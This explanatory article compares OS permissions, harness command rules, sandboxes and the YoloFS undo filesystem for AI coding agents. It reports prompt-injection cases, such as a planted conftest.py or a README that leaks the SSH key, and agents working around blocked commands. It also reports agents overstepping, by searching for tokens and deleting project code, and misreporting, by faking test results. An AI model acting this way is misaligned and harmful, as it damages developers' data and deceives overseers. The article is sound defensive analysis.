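# Should AI coding agents rely on operating-system permissions or their own command restrictions?

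## What decides which actions a coding agent can take

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work on a computer. It reads and edits files, runs tests, installs libraries and saves changes to version control, with little help from the person who set the task. Examples include Codex (from OpenAI), Claude Code (from Anthropic) and Vibe (from Mistral). These agents often run on the developer's own machine, among the developer's files, so something has to determine which commands they may run and which files they may open.

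There are three main ways to decide which actions a coding agent can take. The agent can have the same access as the person who started it. The agent's software can check each command against its own lists of what it allows and forbids. Or the operating system can give the agent less access than the person has. Products combine these methods freely, but the methods act at different moments and use different information, and much of the argument over which is best is about those differences.

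### A failing test on a full laptop

Suppose a developer works on a Linux laptop under an account named `dev`. The folder `~/shop`, inside the account's home folder (`~`), contains the code for a web shop. One of its tests, `tests/test_invoice.py`, has started to fail because an invoice total is a cent too low. The developer starts a coding agent in `~/shop` and asks it to fix the failing test.

The same laptop holds an SSH key, a file that lets anyone who has it log in to the company's servers and push code to its repositories. It also holds a cloud token, which gives similar access to the company's online storage, and `~/payroll`, a second project unrelated to the shop.

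| On the laptop | What the developer can do | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Code and tests in `~/shop` | Read, change, delete | Read and change |
| Version history in `~/shop/.git` | Read, change, delete | Read, at most |
| Python and its libraries | Read and run | Read and run |
| The folder for temporary files | Read and write | Read and write |
| The second project, `~/payroll` | Read, change, delete | Nothing |
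| The SSH key | Read, copy, log in with it | Nothing |
| The cloud token | Read, copy, create and delete storage with it | Nothing |
| The internet | Connect to any address | Nothing, unless a library is missing |
| Other programs running as `dev` | Stop them | Nothing |

The developer can't access other people's accounts or change the system's settings without an administrator's password. But within their own account, the developer can do far more than fixing a one-cent rounding error requires.

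### From a proposal to an open file

*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that a model only proposes a tool call, and another program has to execute it. A tool is an operation the model can request, such as "run a shell command" or "edit a file". The program that executes these requests is called the harness.

The harness first builds a prompt from the developer's request, the conversation so far and a description of the tools. The model, which usually runs on a company's servers, replies with structured text equivalent to "run `pytest tests/test_invoice.py`" (pytest is a common Python test runner). Nothing has happened on the laptop yet. If the harness accepts the proposal, it runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In Codex, according to OpenAI, this cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message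 to the user. Fixing the invoice might take a dozen rounds of running the test, reading the error, opening a file and trying a change.

A harness can apply its own rules after the model proposes a command and before the command runs, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide for developers who write their own harness, warns that running arbitrary shell commands can be dangerous. It tells developers to add a sandbox or to add code that checks commands against strict lists before they reach the system shell.

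Once the harness goes ahead, it asks the operating system for a new process, which is a running copy of a program. Every Linux process has user and group IDs, numbers that identify a user account and the groups it belongs to. According to *credentials(7)* in the Linux man-pages, a child process starts with copies of its parent's IDs and keeps its real user ID when it loads a different program. So if the developer logs in as `dev`, the terminal, the harness started from it, the shell, pytest and anything pytest starts all run as `dev`, without anyone having to grant the agent permissions.

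Programs that an administrator has marked to run with their owner's identity are an exception. The best known is `sudo`, which runs a command as the administrator, normally after asking for a password. If the developer has turned off the password prompt, the agent can also run commands as the administrator.

When pytest tries to open a file for reading, the kernel, the core of the operating system, follows the file's path one folder at a time, including any links. The process must have permission to search each folder. The file itself has an owner, a group and nine permission bits. The owner, the group and everyone else each have three bits, one each for reading, writing and executing. According to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel uses the owner's bits if the process's user ID matches the owner, the group's bits if one of the process's groups matches, and the last three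 bits otherwise. The administrator's account, root, bypasses nearly all of these checks.

The SSH key's permission bits are normally `rw-------`, which means that only its owner can read or write it. This protects the key from every other ordinary account on the laptop, but not from pytest, because pytest runs as `dev` and `dev` owns the key. The kernel doesn't receive the instruction "fix the failing test". Its ordinary file check compares IDs with permission bits, so the result is the same whether the developer typed the command or a model proposed it.

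### Three places to put the decision

With **inherited permissions**, the agent's processes can do whatever the user who started them can do, and the kernel's ordinary permission check is the only one. The coding agent Pi works this way when a user runs it directly. According to its documentation, Pi and its child processes have the same file access as the account that launched Pi. It does not ask for approval each time the model requests a tool. The folder where Pi starts is only the default place for its tools to work, so starting it in `~/shop` does not protect files in `~/payroll`. Pi's developers tell users to treat the model's commands as untrusted, and they recommend a container or virtual machine to anyone who wants a real boundary.

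**Rules in the harness** move the decision forward to the moment before the process exists. A command rule is a pattern that the harness compares with the text of a command, and a path rule does the same with the names and locations of files. An allowlist holds what may run without asking; the harness refuses everything else or shows the user an approval prompt, which is a request to permit one action before it runs. A denylist holds what may never run, and everything else may still go through. (How the patterns match, and what slips between them, is a long story of its own.)

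The harness acts earlier than the kernel, but it has information that the kernel lacks, including the full text of the command, the developer's request and the conversation. For a call that needs approval, Mistral's Vibe first applies the user's lists, then reuses any approval the user has already given for the same call in that session, and only then passes the call to a second model, which judges it from the request and the tool's arguments. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement, in which file reads and edits inside the project go straight through, while shell commands that no rule has already allowed go to a judging model. That model gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that they cannot sway the judging model toward a bad decision, and the output of earlier commands, which might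 contain hostile text. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that Anthropic was making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans from 14 August.

The harness cannot determine what a program will do once it is running. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user and the software around it to a kernel that stands between that user and the machine. The comparison is inexact, because hardware keeps ordinary programs out of a real kernel, whereas a harness is usually an ordinary program itself, running as `dev` like the commands it is supposed to restrict. Pirch and colleagues examined four general-purpose assistants of the OpenClaw type, which are not strictly coding agents, and found that all four enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege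 level at which they processed incoming text.

With **narrowed permissions**, the operating system again decides what the agent can do, but gives the agent's processes fewer permissions than the user has. A sandbox is an environment with such limits, which also apply to every process started inside it. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how Windows lets a sandboxed command write to a file only if both the ordinary user identity and at least one identity on a separate, restricted list have the right to write there. By default, Codex lets commands read files almost anywhere but write only inside the working folder, and it blocks internet access. According to OpenAI's documentation, the same limits apply to Git, package managers and test runners when Codex starts them. The documentation treats approval as a separate control, which determines when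 Codex must ask before crossing the sandbox's boundary.

As with inherited permissions, the operating system decides whether to allow an action when a process tries to open a file or a connection. It checks the actual file and process, however the command was worded. But the process now carries a mark that distinguishes it from the developer's other programs. The task still doesn't affect the decision, except through limits someone chose before the command started.

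Pytest automatically loads a file named `conftest.py` if it finds one among the tests. Suppose somebody has added a few lines to that file that read the SSH key and send it to a web address. With inherited permissions, both steps succeed. They also succeed under a harness with pytest on its allowlist, because `pytest tests/test_invoice.py` matches the rule and the harness starts the process. In Codex's default sandbox, the read succeeds but the connection fails. If the lines print the key instead, though, it goes into the next prompt with the rest of the output, and so to the company that runs the model.

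In the opposite case, the model proposes `rm tests/test_invoice.py`, which deletes the test, so nothing fails any more. An operating-system limit that lets the agent edit the shop's tests helps little, since emptying a file does the same damage as deleting it. The harness can compare the command with the request, and it can at least ask the developer whether this is what "fix" meant.

### Ambient authority, least privilege and the confused deputy

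Computer security researchers had named the main problems decades before anyone connected a language model to a shell.

The first is ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Its example is Unix file permissions. A program that calls `open()` passes a file name without presenting a key or stating which of its rights it wants to use, and the call succeeds or fails. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the right person walks up to it. Pytest can open the SSH key in the same way, because any process running as `dev` can.

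The alternative they favour is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. A program that holds only a capability for `~/shop` can't open the key by naming it, because knowing a file's name doesn't grant access to it.

The right-hand column of the table illustrates the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argue that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because a program with fewer privileges does less damage when it goes wrong.

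Almost everyone agrees with the principle of least privilege, but it is hard to apply to a coding agent for two reasons. The first is that ordinary permissions attach to accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity to which a system grants authorizations a "principal", and on the laptop the developer and the agent are the same principal. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system in 2003 that treated individual processes as separate subjects, and for that reason they rated least privilege "infeasible" under Unix file permissions. Narrowed permissions in effect repair this defect.

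The other reason is that nobody knows in advance exactly which permissions an agent will need. The maker of a phone app can list its permissions once, because the app does a fixed set of things. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, contrast this with a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker. The agent needs access to that page and write access to one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose write access to the comment box. The correct privileges can't be determined until the user types the request, and requests tend to be vague. Even in the small invoice example, the table's entry for internet access is tentative, because the developer may not learn that a library is missing until the test runs.

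The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a folder named SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in that folder so that it could record statistics about its own use. The folder also held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

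Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to keep them apart. It should have used the user's authority to write the debugging output, and the write would then have failed. He also considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse any output file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate reasons to put output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but that was not the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to modify the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The system's general conditions for opening a file had become so complicated that they took fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down.

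A coding agent fits this pattern with one change. In the simplest case it has only the developer's authority, but it takes directions from many sources, such as the request, a README file, an error message, or a web page. Miller and colleagues describe the general problem as applying one party's authorization to a resource named by another. That happens if a sentence in a downloaded library sends the agent to the SSH key. Hardy's remedy was to use separate capabilities, one for the statistics file and another, supplied by the user, for the debugging output. Capabilities solve only part of the problem for an agent. If the agent has a capability only for `~/shop`, no text can direct it to the key. But the library's text can still misdirect it inside `~/shop`, because that text arrives in the same prompt as the developer's instructions.

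### Mistakes, overreach and prompt injection

The harm discussed so far has come from a planted file or an unlucky command. The cause matters because a control that works well against one cause may do little about another. Anthropic distinguishes several causes in its account of auto mode, and three matter most here.

A model can do harm by mistake. For example, if the invoice test needs an empty database, the agent might reset one that the whole team shares because it mistook it for the shop's test database.

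A model can also do more than the user asked. Suppose the test fails because it cannot download a sample invoice from the company's storage. The agent searches the home folder, finds the cloud token and uses it to get the test running, although the developer never agreed to that. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a similar case, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Another agent in the log uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" and says it is tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. It is also hard to separate clearly from a mistake. For example, Anthropic counts the deletion of remote branches after a misread instruction as overeager, but it could equally be called an error.

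Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text written by an outsider as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a library's README might tell the reader to upload the contents of `~/.ssh` "for verification" before running the tests. A model may comply, even though a person would dismiss the request. Injected text can arrive through source files, comments or command output. It can also arrive through instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, which Pi loads from a project folder by default, even if the user has declined to trust that folder.

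A model can't ignore every instruction that doesn't come from the user. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that agents have to take direction from what they read, or they could not learn to use a tool from its documentation. The researchers compare the problem to programs that load new code while running, which has long troubled security engineers.

Anthropic lists a fourth cause, a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own, and wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice. Such a model would call for similar controls to a prompt-injected one, since both would be working towards a goal the user does not share.

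The kernel applies the same permissions whether an agent opens a file by mistake or because it has been hijacked, since the process and user ID are the same. A sandbox that hides the cloud token therefore hides it in both cases. The cause matters more for rules and judging models. An agent that makes an honest mistake has no reason to disguise the command, so a simple pattern has a fair chance of catching it. An attacker who writes an injection can keep rewording it until something gets through. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, where an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

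## The argument for letting the agent inherit the user's permissions

Some developers would drop the harness's checks altogether. The clearest example is Pi, a coding agent created by Mario Zechner. By default, it gives the model four tools, for reading files, writing files, editing files and running shell commands. According to Pi's README, it has no built-in permission system for files, processes, the network or credentials.

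Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, calls the security measures in other coding agents mostly "security theater", because he thinks they can't protect the user once an agent can write and run code. An agent that can read private data, execute code and reach the network can send the data away. He sees no way to prevent this except cutting off the network, which would leave the agent "mostly useless". He thinks limiting the agent to approved domains can be bypassed too. He also says everybody already runs their agents without checks, in what users call YOLO mode ("you only live once"), so he made that the only mode in his own agent, Pi.

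Zechner doesn't set this out step by step. Put together with the usual complaint about maintaining rules, his reasons come to something like this:

1. A coding agent has to write code and run it.
2. Code that runs can do anything its process may do.
3. So rules about the text of commands don't limit what the agent can do.
4. Those rules still have a cost, because somebody has to maintain them and they block or interrupt legitimate work.
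5. So the harness should drop them, and the agent should run with the user's permissions.

The first three steps are close to right. The fifth doesn't follow from them.

### What running code does to command rules

Step 1 is true of most useful agents, though not of every agent. Pi has an option that limits the model to tools for reading and searching, and Zechner warns readers that they "won't be happy with that". An agent restricted this way could still explain why the invoice is a cent too low, but it couldn't change the code or run the test to check the change. Pi also relies on running code more than most agents do. Ronacher, a programmer who has written about its design, explains that a user who wants a missing feature is supposed to ask the agent to extend itself.

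For step 2, suppose that while fixing the invoice, the model adds a helper to `tests/test_invoice.py` that is meant to delete old sample files but mistakenly points at `~/payroll`. It then proposes `pytest tests/test_invoice.py`, the same command as before. An allowlist that includes pytest permits the command, as it would with the planted `conftest.py`, and Python deletes the second project. A judging model might have flagged the wrong path when the agent edited the test. But to catch such mistakes in every program, the harness would have to predict what each one will do, and some are compiled binaries or download more code as they run.

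So step 3 holds if "limit" means a boundary that the agent's code can't cross. The word "theater" suggests that the rules are also worthless, but the dangers Zechner names in that passage are data theft and hostile text in something the agent reads, not mistakes. A rule that an attacker can get around may still catch a mistake, so it matters how much of the trouble comes from mistakes.

### Accidents and attacks in 290 reports

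Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, covering 13 harnesses and dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

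They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (someone had demonstrated an attack) and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They labelled the first 100 by hand to settle their definitions, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. A report could have several causes, so the counts below overlap.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action | 130 | It deleted files when the user asked it to archive them |
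| The model didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 | The instructions dropped out of the prompt when the harness shortened a long session |
| The model followed injected text | 21 | A web page led it to leak secrets |
| The harness's guardrails failed | 147 | The harness denied a read through its file tool, and the agent read the same file with `cat` |
| The harness's fixed policy didn't suit the task | 130 | A user turned off delete protection for one clean-up, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
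| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 | YOLO mode |
| The approval prompt didn't reveal the effect | 31 | `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever the script contains |

Injected text contributed to 7% of the reports and plain wrong actions to 45%, which weakens the claim that command rules only appear to provide protection. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but didn't escape the character, so the shell interpreted it as the home folder and the agent deleted that instead. A rule requiring approval for every recursive delete would have caught this, provided the user read the prompt.

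An agent can get around a rule without being malicious. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools but not the equivalent shell commands. In 52, a filter on shell commands failed because it checked the command's text and not its effect. If a filter blocks `rm`, for example, an agent can still delete the file with Python's `os.remove`, and an agent trying to finish a task may treat the refusal as an error to work around. Command rules therefore guard fairly well against a careless first attempt, but less well when the agent tries again.

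The counts don't measure how often these incidents happen. People post about filters that failed and rarely about ones that worked, so the collection probably makes guardrails look worse than they are. It also can't show whether developers who use Pi lose more files than developers whose harness has rules, because nobody knows how many sessions of either kind ended without trouble.

### Inheriting permissions from a smaller account

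Step 5 would be a poor conclusion even if command rules were worthless. According to step 2, the agent's code can do whatever its process can do. If that is the problem, the obvious remedy is to give the process fewer permissions. The argument omits this option and goes straight from "rules don't work" to "full access."

In practice, Pi's developers do consider them. Zechner ends his passage by telling anyone who is uncomfortable with full access to run Pi in a container, or to use a different tool if they need "(faux) guardrails". Pi's guide to isolation describes four set-ups:

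- **Plain Docker** runs all of Pi in a container, an environment with its own view of the files. If the developer starts it from `~/shop` with the suggested command, that is the only project folder that appears inside, and `~/payroll` and the SSH key are absent. Edits still reach the real `~/shop`, so a deletion there is a real deletion. The key for the model provider also goes into the container, where any command can read it.
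- **Docker Sandboxes** can keep the provider's real key outside. The agent's environment holds a placeholder, and a proxy substitutes the key when a request leaves.
- **OpenShell**, from NVIDIA, adds policies for files, processes, the network and credentials.
- **Gondolin** leaves Pi on the host and runs the commands from its built-in tools in a small virtual machine. The commands inherit the host's environment variables, so they could read a cloud token stored in one. Tools from other extensions still run on the host unless their developers route them into the virtual machine.

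A container also addresses much of the objection about network access. Zechner says data theft requires private data, the ability to run code, and a network connection. He considers removing the connection, but a container can keep most of the private data out of the agent's reach. An agent that has never had access to the SSH key can't send it anywhere, even with unrestricted network access. The agent can still leak the shop's code and any credentials the developer passes into the container.

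Cutting off the network also limits the agent less than he suggests, at least for some jobs. Codex blocks internet access for commands by default, and the invoice job doesn't need it unless a library is missing. His argument is stronger when the agent must install packages or look things up.

Isolation makes some work harder. ptgamr points out in *A Pi setup with permission, sandbox, and auto-review* that a container becomes awkward when the project depends on Docker or other services on the host. NVIDIA's sandbox for Pi runs it as an unprivileged user that can write to little more than its own folder and the temporary folder. The sandbox also blocks GitHub and npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, so a missing library stops the work until an operator selects a policy that permits access.

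Step 5 makes two separate claims, that the harness should add no rules of its own and that the agent should inherit its permissions from the developer's everyday account. A developer who runs Pi in a container, or under the dedicated user account that Pi's safety guide mentions, accepts the first and rejects the second. The premises give some support to the first and almost none to the second, but a developer who just types `pi` in `~/shop` puts both into effect.

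### Access meant for a person

Another problem with the second claim is that the company gave the developer an SSH key on the assumption that a person would decide when to use it. That person knows which server the customers depend on, would probably hesitate before deleting anything there, and is accountable for the result. A process that inherits the developer's user ID does not inherit that knowledge, caution or accountability. It may also follow instructions in a README file, which is the confused deputy problem again. Most of the developer's access is unnecessary for the task, so granting it violates the principle of least privilege.

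Zhong and colleagues found 50 reports in which the model understood the task but went beyond it. One user asked for a file in the project, and the agent searched the entire home folder. Another asked the agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Narrower permissions could have stopped the first agent but probably not the second, because it needed to be able to change the folder it was working in.

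A defender of Pi could reply that developers already give their full access to software they haven't read. Pytest, its plugins and the install scripts of a hundred libraries all run as `dev`, and hardly anyone gives them separate accounts. That's true, and it is one reason attacks through compromised libraries do so much damage. But a test runner does roughly the same thing each time, whereas an agent chooses its next command based on whatever text is in the prompt. An agent's past good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence that it will behave well today.

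Better arguments for inheritance concern simplicity. One is that the developer has only one policy to keep track of. With rules in the harness, the developer has to track both the harness's lists and the kernel's permissions, and the two can conflict. With Pi, whether the agent can open `~/payroll` depends only on the operating system, and the developer can check with `ls -l`.

Inheriting the user's permissions also makes it easier to predict what the agent can do, though not what it will do. Zechner built Pi partly because Claude Code's prompt and tools changed with every release, which broke his workflows. Default command rules can change too, and they are hard to know. Zhong and colleagues counted 120 in Codex, spread over 4,700 lines of code, and about 150 in Claude Code, whose rules are not public. Few users could predict whether these rules will allow a given command.

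The third argument is that the harness causes no false denials. Any refusal comes from the operating system, and the developer would have run into it too.

Pi keeps the first two advantages when it runs in a container. It keeps only part of the third, because the harness still blocks nothing but the container may lack a compiler or a service that the project needs. The main argument for full access over a container is therefore convenience, which matters when configuring the container would take an afternoon.

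Some of Pi's users evidently want permission rules back. Pi's package README says users can build their own confirmation step as an extension, and *@gotgenes/pi-permission-system* (gotgenes, 2026) is an extension that enforces permissions inside Pi. Its package page showed about 46,500 downloads a month for the version of 28 October. That figure includes automated installations, so it doesn't measure the number of users, but it suggests that not everybody prefers YOLO mode.

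### Undoing changes instead of forbidding them

Another argument for broad access is that users can reverse whatever the agent gets wrong. Pi's safety guide recommends snapshots, backups or version control before substantial changes, but adds that these don't replace isolation.

Recovery often fails at present. Zhong and colleagues analysed the impact of 207 incidents and exploits. Of these, 44% involved unwanted writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets, and in 42% the harm reached beyond the project folder. Among the cases where the researchers could tell how recovery went, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring a backup, and 40% left some or all of the loss permanent.

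The agent's own account is little help in finding the damage. Among cases where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%, for instance by producing fake test results.

The usual tools for undoing changes have large gaps. Git misses files outside the repository and files the developer has set it to ignore, which often include the sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in `.git`, an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot have their own undo features, but Zhong and colleagues reported in an earlier draft of the paper that these track only changes made with the built-in tools. Shell commands accounted for 65% of the damage in their data.

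The proposed alternative, YoloFS, is a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent and the real files. Each agent command runs with YoloFS as its root folder, so the command and every program it starts can reach files only through YoloFS.

Suppose the agent runs a script that rewrites `tests/test_invoice.py` and deletes a folder of sample invoices. When the script opens the test for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and records in memory that the path now leads to the copy, which the script then changes. For the deleted folder, YoloFS only marks the path as absent. The agent sees the altered project while the originals stay on the disk, and a journal records each change. The developer then reviews the net result and either commits it to the real files or discards it. The agent can't commit, because YoloFS identifies the agent's processes by their root folder and refuses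 the request.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the developer can see what went wrong and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

This doesn't restrict reading, so YoloFS also has rules for paths. A rule can allow access, deny it, make the path read-only, or require the user to decide, either for all access or only for writing. A path without its own rule follows the rule of the nearest enclosing folder that has one. When the user has to decide, YoloFS pauses the program mid-access and shows the path, the operation and the program's name. If the planted lines in `conftest.py` try to open the SSH key, the developer sees a request to read that file, whereas a prompt to approve the command would have shown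 only `pytest`. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. The user, but not the agent, can change the rules during a session.

### How well the agents corrected themselves

Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. A formatter deleted documentation, for example, and a packaging command deleted the source code. In some projects the agent could read the harmful script beforehand, while in others the damage came through several layers of scripts or from a compiled program without source code. The researchers gave the agents no hint to look for trouble.

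| Agent | Result on the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10 failures; asked the user once |
| Copilot | 10 failures; asked the user once |
| Gemini | 9 failures; didn't manage to run the command twice |
| Codex | Asked the user every time, after its sandbox blocked the command |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Reversed the damage in 8; left it for the user to reject in 3 |

The Codex result is hard to score because Codex requested approval to run the command outside the sandbox but showed the command without its hidden effects, so a user might well have approved it. The researchers counted the result as neither a success nor a failure.

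Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both with and without YoloFS, so the improvement came from the list of changed files and the ability to return to an earlier state. In one task, the agent saw that a linter (a program that checks code for likely errors) had deleted two files, judged this unusual for a linter, and restored them.

The three tasks the agent didn't correct show where this approach is weak. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent noticed the deletion but took it for normal deployment. An installer reset the project's configuration, a repair tool did much the same, and the agent judged both changes correct. YoloFS still held the changes back from the real files, but a program stood in for the user in these tests, so it is unknown how many developers would have spotted the missing folder in a list of changes at the end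 of a long session. The final review comes only once and shows actual effects, but it could still become one more prompt that people approve without reading.

The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code with YoloFS completed 99% of them and needed 0.4 user decisions per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, 1.3 for Copilot and 2.2 for Gemini. Codex also needed 0.4 and completed all the tasks. It has no such staging but limits prompts with a sandbox that leaves the project writable, so undo isn't the only way to reduce interruptions. Codex needed more tool calls (1.8 per task against 1.1) because commands failed in the sandbox and had to run again outside it. The tasks were too short to test how well either design works over hours of use.

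Speed is unlikely to deter anyone from using YoloFS. In a trial that involved building and patching the Linux kernel, it took as long as the ordinary filesystem, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Harm that undo can't reach

Undo is a good substitute for restriction when the agent changes local files, and it is better for changes inside the project, where the agent needs to write and a sandbox normally lets it. More than half of the harmful cases stayed inside the project. If the model empties the failing test, for example, staging lets the developer restore it.

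Restoring the laptop's files does not undo a leak. Once the agent has read the SSH key and sent it elsewhere, the developer has to replace the key and find out who used it in the meantime. About one in six of the harmful cases was a leak.

The same goes for anything that happens outside the filesystem. YoloFS can't recall an email, undo a push to a shared repository, or restore online storage that the agent deleted with the cloud token. Zhong and colleagues exclude such effects from their design. YoloFS might not be able to undo changes even to a database on the same laptop. If the database server was already running outside YoloFS, the agent's command only sends it a request, and the server changes its own files directly.

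By default, YoloFS asks before the agent accesses the home folder, so the agent doesn't automatically get all of the developer's access. YoloFS lets the agent change the project freely because it can reverse those changes, but restricts reading because a read can't be undone. Running Pi on the developer's everyday account, with Git for recovery, provides neither the complete record of changes nor the check on reading.

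## How command allowlists and denylists decide, and what they miss

Most coding agents, unlike Pi, check a command against rules before running it. Suppose the developer of the web shop has given the harness four rules, in which the star stands for any text:

| List | Rule | Why the developer wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | `git push *` | Only people should publish code |
| Ask first | `pip install *` | Somebody should look at new Python libraries |
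| Allowed | `pytest *` | The agent needs to run the tests |
| Allowed | `git *` | Most Git commands do no harm here |

### Forbidden, then ask, then allowed

When the model proposes a command, the harness first checks it against the forbidden rules and blocks it if one matches. If none does, the harness checks the ask rules, and a match there brings up an approval prompt. It checks the allow rules last. `git push origin main` matches both the table's ban on pushing and its general permission for Git, and the harness blocks the command because it checks the ban first. `git status` matches only the permission, so it runs.

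Claude Code follows this order, and Anthropic notes that a more specific rule gets no priority. If a user forbids every `aws` command (`aws` controls Amazon's cloud services) but allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks `aws s3 ls`. A user can therefore make exceptions to a permission but not to a ban. Codex gets the same results by applying the strictest of all the rules that match, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. Zed's *Tool Permissions* gives the same order for the agent in the Zed code editor, plus a few built-in bans that the user can't lift.

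According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, this open-source agent instead applies the last matching rule, so users write the broad rule first and the exceptions after it. They can therefore block all Git commands except `git status`, which Claude Code's order prevents. The order of the lines also matters. If the developer copied the table's four rules into OpenCode in the same order, with `git *` last, the agent could push.

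### Exact, prefix and wildcard rules

An exact rule matches only one command. If the developer allows exactly `pytest tests/test_invoice.py`, Claude Code won't apply the rule when the agent adds `-v` for more detailed output.

A prefix rule matches every command that begins the same way. Codex splits the command into words and compares them in order with the words in the rule, so a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, also covers `gh pr view 7888`. Matching whole words keeps a rule from covering a different program whose name starts with the same letters. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, permission for `git` covers `git status` but not `gitk`.

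Wildcard rules are the most flexible and the easiest to get wrong. In Claude Code, a star can stand for several words, and a space before it changes what the rule matches. The rule `ls *` matches `ls -la` but not `lsof`, while `ls*` matches both. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* still listed `git * main` as a sample allow rule, which matches both `git merge main` and `git push origin main`. The sample had a separate ban on pushing, but a user who copied only the allow rule would have allowed more than they probably meant to. Anthropic now tells users to put the star after the Git subcommand, such as `merge`, and Claude Code warns at startup about allow rules that don't.

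Users often don't write these patterns themselves. They click something like "don't ask again", and the harness determines how much of the command to save. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven agents, found that OpenCode does this with a dictionary of about 130 entries that a language model wrote. The entry for Git keeps two words, so a user who permanently approves one commit has approved `git commit *`.

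### Several commands on one line

A shell lets users join commands on one line. For example, `cd ~/shop && pytest` moves to the shop's folder and then runs the tests. If a harness checks only the start of the line against its rules, allowing the first command also allows whatever follows.

In an undated forum post, *Serious permissions model for auto-run commands*, a Cursor user complained that the only way at the time to let the agent run commands without prompting was a list of permitted command prefixes. The user wanted the agent to run the test suite freely, but it tended to change folder and apply infrastructure changes in a single line. The user feared that allowing the folder change would also let the infrastructure changes through. The post reports no case of this happening and no test of how Cursor handled such lines. The user suggested allowing one specific command with its arguments,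 or approving a command for the rest of a chat.

Claude Code handles this problem by splitting the line into its separate commands. The line runs without a prompt only if every command in it is allowed, and a deny or ask rule takes effect if it matches any one of them. `git status && git push` therefore won't run without a prompt if `git push` isn't allowed. If the user permanently approves a joined command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five.

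Codex splits a line into separate commands and checks each one if the line contains only plain words and the usual joining symbols. It treats a line with more complicated shell features as a single command, without trying to interpret it, so permission for `pytest` doesn't extend to the rest of the line. OpenCode may also check the parts separately, and one forbidden part blocks the whole line.

By October 2025, after the complaint, Cursor had moved the allowlist to a setting named "Legacy Terminal Tool", according to a reply in *Running in Sandbox vs Allowlist* (2025). Since version 3.6, released in May 2026, the default has been Auto-review, described in Cursor's *Run Modes*. This mode runs allowlisted commands at once, runs other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and has a judging model review the rest. Users who want fixed rules can still choose an allowlist mode without the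 judging model. A separate protection can require approval before the agent deletes files.

An allowlist entry can now combine a command with a pattern for its arguments, which is close to what the user asked for. But Cursor's *permissions.json reference* still describes prefix matching and doesn't explain what happens to joined commands. It also calls allowlists a best-effort convenience and "not a security guarantee", a fair warning that the user probably wanted from the start.

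### Commands that no rule mentions

None of the developer's four rules matches `ruff check`, which looks for mistakes in Python code. A pure allowlist would block the command or trigger a request for approval, and a pure denylist would let it run.

A developer who leaves a harmless command off an allowlist notices straight away, because the omission interrupts the work. Leaving a harmful command off a denylist has no visible effect until the agent runs it. Largely for this reason, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975 that systems decide access by permission rather than exclusion.

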